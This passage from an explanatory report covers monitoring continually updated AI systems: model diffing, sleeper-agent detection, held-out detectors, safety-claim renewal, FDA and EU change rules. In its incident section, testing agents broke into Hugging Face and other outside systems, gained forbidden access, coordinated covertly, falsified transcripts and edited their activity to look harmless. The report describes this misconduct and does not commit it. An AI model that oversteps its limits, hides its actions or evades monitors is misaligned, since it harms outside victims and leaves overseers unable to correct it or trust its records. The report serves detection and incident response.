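However, crosscoders can produce misleading results. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that a simpler dictionary, trained only on the differences between the two models' activity, avoided the artefacts found with crosscoders and revealed many more patterns specific to one model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, found that earlier crosscoders struggle when training changes only a narrow part of a model's behaviour. Their version prioritises patterns that differ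 between the models. On 10 deliberately altered models with 1 to 9 billion weights, it reliably found patterns that caused the altered behaviour, but it performed only as well as methods that use no such dictionary.

Faults may be easier to detect in these tests than in real updates. Narrow training can leave obvious signs, as the title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) indicates. An ordinary update changes many things at once, most of them on purpose, so a fault could be one unfamiliar pattern among hundreds.

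Developers have an advantage over outsiders here because they have the training data and the checkpoints from before and after an update. A 2024 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on the internals of its models, describes a method that uses these to separate the effect of new data from the effect of changes in the model. The method isolated patterns linked to behaviour that researchers had hidden in "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only after a trigger.

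### Keeping some detectors out of training

If developers train a system against every detector they have, they can't tell whether it has improved or learned to avoid detection. In the earlier cheating example, training moved all 100 daily cheats to the hidden kind, and alarms fell from 74 to 10. Suppose the operators also had a detector that played no part in training and caught half of each kind of cheat. It would have raised 50 alarms a day both before and after training. The operators would have seen from the disagreement that the first detector no longer worked.

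Tests lose value in a similar way when developers use them to choose between versions. Suppose a version must get through 100 test situations without failing. A version that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. If developers try 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. A version that passed would still have about a 95% chance of failing a second set of 100 situations that played no part in the choice.

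Zhou and colleagues recommend an independent evaluator, a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the improvement process can't read, train on or modify. Even then, the results stop being independent evidence once they influence later updates. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new tasks, and they can learn from the failures a task reveals only if they replace it afterwards.

### Renewing a safety claim

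Engineers who have shown that one version of a system is safe must decide how much of that evidence still applies to the next, a problem called assurance renewal. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines a safety argument with four claims: the system's current configuration is safe; when it learns, it moves to another safe configuration; if it can't, it moves safely into a fail-safe state; and the fail-safe state is itself safe.

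Continued learning mainly tests the second claim. Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for it to later work, but they say that engineers must revisit a safety argument when the predictions behind it stop holding. What they have to recheck depends on what changed. These examples are adapted from Zhou and colleagues' survey:

| What changed | Earlier evidence | What to check before reusing it |
|---|---|---|
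| Policy | Measured rates of harm in tests | Rates in both old and current conditions |
| Sensors, motors or timing | Proof that the system stays in a safe region | Whether readings, physical limits and timing still fit the proof |
| Monitor or its inputs | False alarm rate | Missed hazards, delay and whether recovery is still possible |
| Version chosen after repeated testing | Statistical guarantee | Whether reuse of the same test results has invalidated it |

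Operators also have to limit the total risk over many updates. If each update's chance of causing a serious violation has a known upper limit, the chance of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of those limits. Operators who accept a 5% risk over a year of weekly updates can therefore allow each update about 0.1%. This holds even if the violations aren't independent, but each limit must be valid for the version it covers, and an estimate from an old version may not apply to a new one.

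### Rules for systems that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get approval for planned changes in advance. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), makers should submit a plan that describes the changes, gives a method for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their impact. They then don't need a new application for each covered change (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

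Under the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance, manufacturers must set the acceptance criteria beforehand. If a new version of the algorithm fails those criteria, or a significant change falls outside the plan, the manufacturer will probably need a new application. Manufacturers should test on data new to the algorithm, generally from sites that supplied no training data. Plans can also cover "continuous learning", in which software updates the model without human review.

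The guidance also deals with the moving baseline. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device had a change plan, US law requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A later version can become the standard only after the FDA clears it in a new application, so a series of small declines can't lower the standard unnoticed.

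There is little experience with devices that learn constantly. Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that the FDA had not yet authorised any adaptive AI-enabled device. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most makers of AI-enabled devices don't use change plans. The FDA has also drafted broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, but MedTech Dive reported in spring 2026 that it was not yet final.

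The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, which need a new conformity assessment (the check that they meet the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), a change in a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

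Advance approval works best for changes that someone can describe beforehand, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls, which nobody at the company would have listed as a planned change. Testing against a plan reveals such a fault only if one of the acceptance criteria happens to measure it.

### One update cycle

Consider a coding agent that must not change a company's production database. It completes 20,000 runs a day, and its developers release a new version every week (invented figures). They could divide the work like this:

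| Part of the monitoring | What happens at each update |
|---|---|
| Rule that blocks commands to the production database | Nothing, unless the agent's tools or permissions change |
| Fixed set of 2,000 situations | Run on the new version, and review every changed result |
| Comparison of checkpoints | Examine the patterns that changed most |
| Probe for deceptive answers | Retrain and retest it on labelled answers from the new version |
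| Chain-of-thought monitor | Measure its recall again with planted misbehaviour |
| Sealed set | Run once, on the version chosen for release |
| CUSUM test on failures | Keep the original 1% baseline and carry the score over |
| Alarm threshold for unusual runs | Set it again from normal runs of the new version |

The developers spend the first two days on tests, then give the new version 5% of the work, or 1,000 runs a day. Collecting the 2,995 normal runs needed to hold the false alarm rate to 0.1% takes three days. During that time, people have to review more of the new version's runs by hand, because its threshold isn't ready. If the new threshold is much higher than the old one, the developers should find out why before adopting it. Zhou and colleagues warn that raising a threshold merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety.

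Suppose an update has taught the agent to fix failed tests by restoring an old backup over the production database. The rule doesn't block this because it doesn't mention the restore tool. The fixed and sealed sets can each expose the fault only if they include a situation that offers that tool. If both miss it, the operators depend on the monitors, or on a colleague who notices missing data. Afterwards they can add the restore tool to the rule, which will then cover every later version of the agent.

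Testing and calibration take five days of this weekly cycle. A company that releases a version every five hours can't fit them in. It can speed up testing by using more traffic and automatic labels, or it can release less often. Otherwise, its newest version runs with detectors calibrated on an older one, and only the rules about actions are fully up to date.

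## How real failures were noticed and what followed the alarm

In 2026, several organisations found that AI agents had gone beyond their intended limits and acted against real systems. Most of the agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests, so these cases are weak evidence about ordinary use. They show which signals people noticed, how long detection took, and what can go wrong after an alarm.

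### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, in an environment it intended to isolate from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running these models broke into Hugging Face's production systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents were involved in the attack.

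Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise in its security signals, and a combination of these signals pointed to the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery to earlier that week. Since the company cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July, the delay was about two to three days.

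That was still long enough for the agents to take most of their actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of the agents' reconstructed actions. Of the 12,699 actions from 11 to 13 July, 91% took place on the first two days, a weekend.

Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was a group of AI agents, but not whose they were. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity by internal accounts. According to OpenAI, this activity came from agents acting against OpenAI's own infrastructure and was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating it, however, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it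 had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. It had taken OpenAI nine days, and help from Hugging Face, to connect its agents with the attack.

There had been earlier signs:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, the monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
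- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that some had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The 27 June alert was correct and came two weeks before the intrusion, so the failure was in the judgement that followed rather than in the measurement. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. The judgement was probably also harder because network scanning looks less alarming when the agents' assigned task is hacking.

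OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened. The claim therefore doesn't show what share of future incidents the monitoring would catch, or how many false alarms it would raise.

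### Delays from hours to months

OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

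Anthropic had the evidence in its records from the start. In four of the six runs, the model eventually identified its target as real in its written reasoning but continued anyway. A chain-of-thought monitor might have flagged those sentences as the model wrote them. Anthropic agrees that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

In another of the incidents, an outside defence worked much faster. A model had published a malicious software package, and the package registry's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 real systems. Even after the removal, Anthropic didn't know that its model had gone out of bounds.

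The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unauthorised activity in its own tests while they were still running. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

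Two further cases show the range of delays. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent tried another route after Australia's Medicare website refused it access, but this became known only in August. In March, an incident with an internal agent at Meta lasted about two hours, so whoever ended it must have noticed within that time.

| Case | Began | Noticed | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, seen by the victim | 11 July | 13 July | Hugging Face, from a combination of security signals | 2 to 3 days |
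| The same intrusion, seen by the operator | 11 July | 20 July | OpenAI, from matching credentials found after an unrelated alert | 9 days |
| Anthropic's tests | April (earliest) | 23 to 24 July | Anthropic, by searching stored runs | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | AISI, from unusual data transfers | About 3 days |
| Medicare website | 18 June | August | – | 6 to 11 weeks |
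| Meta's internal agent | March | March | – | At most about 2 hours |

### What these cases can and can't show

General security monitoring, which watches things like network traffic and account use, raised the alarm at Hugging Face, OpenAI and AISI. It detected side effects of the agents' behaviour but did not assess whether the agents were keeping to their task. AISI says that monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

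No organisation credits a formal rule, an attribution or a probe with raising the alarm, but this is weak evidence against those methods, because a method can't catch a failure if nobody is using it. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, had concentrated on internal coding work, not on research tests like these.

Of the three organisations that published detailed accounts of their own agents, only AISI caught the actions against outsiders through its own alarm while the tests were running. OpenAI learned of the intrusion after the victim, Hugging Face, had stopped it, and Anthropic found its cases by looking back. Outsiders can't be relied on to notice either, as two of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents show. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target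 because it uses AI in its own defence. A similar intrusion elsewhere might have gone on for longer.

The largest problem with this evidence is that it includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose there are 100 incidents, 50 of which cause unusual network traffic, and operators notice 60% of those 50 and 4% of the rest. They would know of 32 incidents, 30 of them because of the traffic. Anyone who studied only those 32 would conclude that unusual traffic reveals 94% of incidents, when it revealed 30%.

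The delays are biased in the same direction. An incident from July 2026 that takes six months to find won't appear in any list before January 2027, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table shows. But the table also leaves out some quick detections, because there may be no incident to report if a runtime monitor blocks an agent's first forbidden action.

What reviewers find also depends on where they look. Anthropic searched cybersecurity tests in which its models could have obtained internet access, so its review couldn't have found other kinds of failure. The Institute for Security and Technology asks whether similar incidents at several organisations mean that the newest models have crossed a common capability threshold. They may have, but the discoveries also cluster in late July because one disclosure prompted others to look, and Anthropic's earliest case was already three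 months old by then.

The counts published by the Loss of Control Observatory, like the number of flags raised against GPT-6 Astra, depend on how much misbehaviour is detected as well as how much occurs. A rising count is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show how fast the problem is growing unless the share of incidents noticed and reported has stayed roughly constant.

### From the alarm to a decision

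Responders have to preserve evidence before they repair anything, because rebuilding a machine can erase it. When OpenAI took its damaged service offline on 5 July, it kept a copy of the storage. Later in the month, files preserved from the outside account supplied the credentials that linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. Even preserved evidence may be unreliable if the agents could alter it. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and METR's data left out some of the relevant activity.

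Investigators also need to be able to analyse the logs quickly. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face recommends choosing and checking such a model before an incident. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the organisation.

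Operators then decide whether to stop the system or only restrict what it can do. OpenAI chose restrictions on 5 and 6 July, and they failed within two days. AISI stopped all related tests and switched off internal access to its most capable models. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, before it had confirmed any incident. Stopping a test does little harm beyond lost time, so AISI's and Anthropic's choices were fairly easy. When customers depend on an agent, operators may first withdraw its most dangerous permissions.

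On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had judged it serious enough to stop. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its chain-of-thought monitors flag concerning activity. It now expects the alerted teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents had read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Under the new time limits, the runs would have stopped by 13:03, before agents read the secrets. The rule is practical only if severe alarms are rare enough for people to investigate each one.

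Stopping a system completely also requires knowing where every copy is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the model family mainly responsible was shut down. They found another checkpoint still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests by type of agent or task.

Once the danger is contained, responders can work out whether they are dealing with a fault, an attack or a false alarm. The answer may depend on whose system it is. Hugging Face treated the intrusion as an attack and reported it to law enforcement, while for OpenAI the same events were a failure of its own models and safeguards. Neither company could have fully explained the events from its own logs alone.

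The limits that people set can also be partly at fault. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment. The prompts also put no limits on where the models could search. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, although it also says one model went to unacceptable lengths. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. Correcting the prompts would probably reduce the problem in both cases but not eliminate it.

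### Establishing the extent and telling others

The first event that people notice is rarely the only one. After noticing one malicious code proposal, AISI used software to search all 122 runs and had experts read the transcripts. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. OpenAI traced its agents' misuse of the internal service back to 20 April, almost three months before the intrusion.

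Such a search is also a detector, and its recall is the share of real cases it finds. If Anthropic's review found only half of the relevant runs (an invented figure), the six known runs would suggest that about six more remain undiscovered. Investigators can estimate recall by planting known examples in the records before they search, as with any other detector.

Responders then have to tell the people affected, who may need to replace passwords or check their own systems. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and contacted the three affected organisations the following Monday. AISI worked with GitHub, where its agent had proposed the code, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had contacted.

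Public reports of some incidents also helped organisations detect others. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review in which Anthropic found cases it had missed for up to 16 weeks. An organisation that keeps an incident quiet may therefore deprive others of the only warning they would get. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the disclosures varied widely in detail and asks what a standard form should contain. A useful minimum would be the dates when an incident began, when someone noticed it and when the operators stopped it, since nobody can calculate a detection delay without them.

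### Indications and warnings

Intelligence agencies have a method for deciding when scattered signs add up to a threat, which they call indications and warning. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply it to AI. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

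- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that the operators didn't intend;
- manipulation of people;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, including access and permissions;
- goal misgeneralisation, as in the coin-collecting agent;
- drift in the model or its behaviour.

They then define a scale of warning levels. These are the criteria in shortened form:

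| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
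| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective, harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use "loss of control" in a stronger sense than this report does. They mean a state in which operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the outcome. The lower levels are meant to give warning before that point.

In August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents at Level 2. In every incident, the agents acted on real systems and acquired resources without authorisation, so Level 2 fits even though all the incidents arose in tests, which could suggest Level 1.

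Level 4 is harder to rule out. The institute finds three indicators in AISI's most serious case: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public, and the intrusion at Hugging Face did measurable harm. But the incidents were not widespread. The summary of the scale leaves out whether a case must meet all the criteria for a level or only one, and the choice between Level 2 and Level 4 depends on this.

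The scale is more useful for tracking overall risk than for handling a single alarm, because a responder can't wait to see whether a pattern appears across the industry. OpenAI is developing triggers for single alarms that would require staff to escalate certain behaviours, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The responders on 27 June had evidence of such coordination in the message board, so such a trigger would have required them to escalate the decision beyond the on-call staff.
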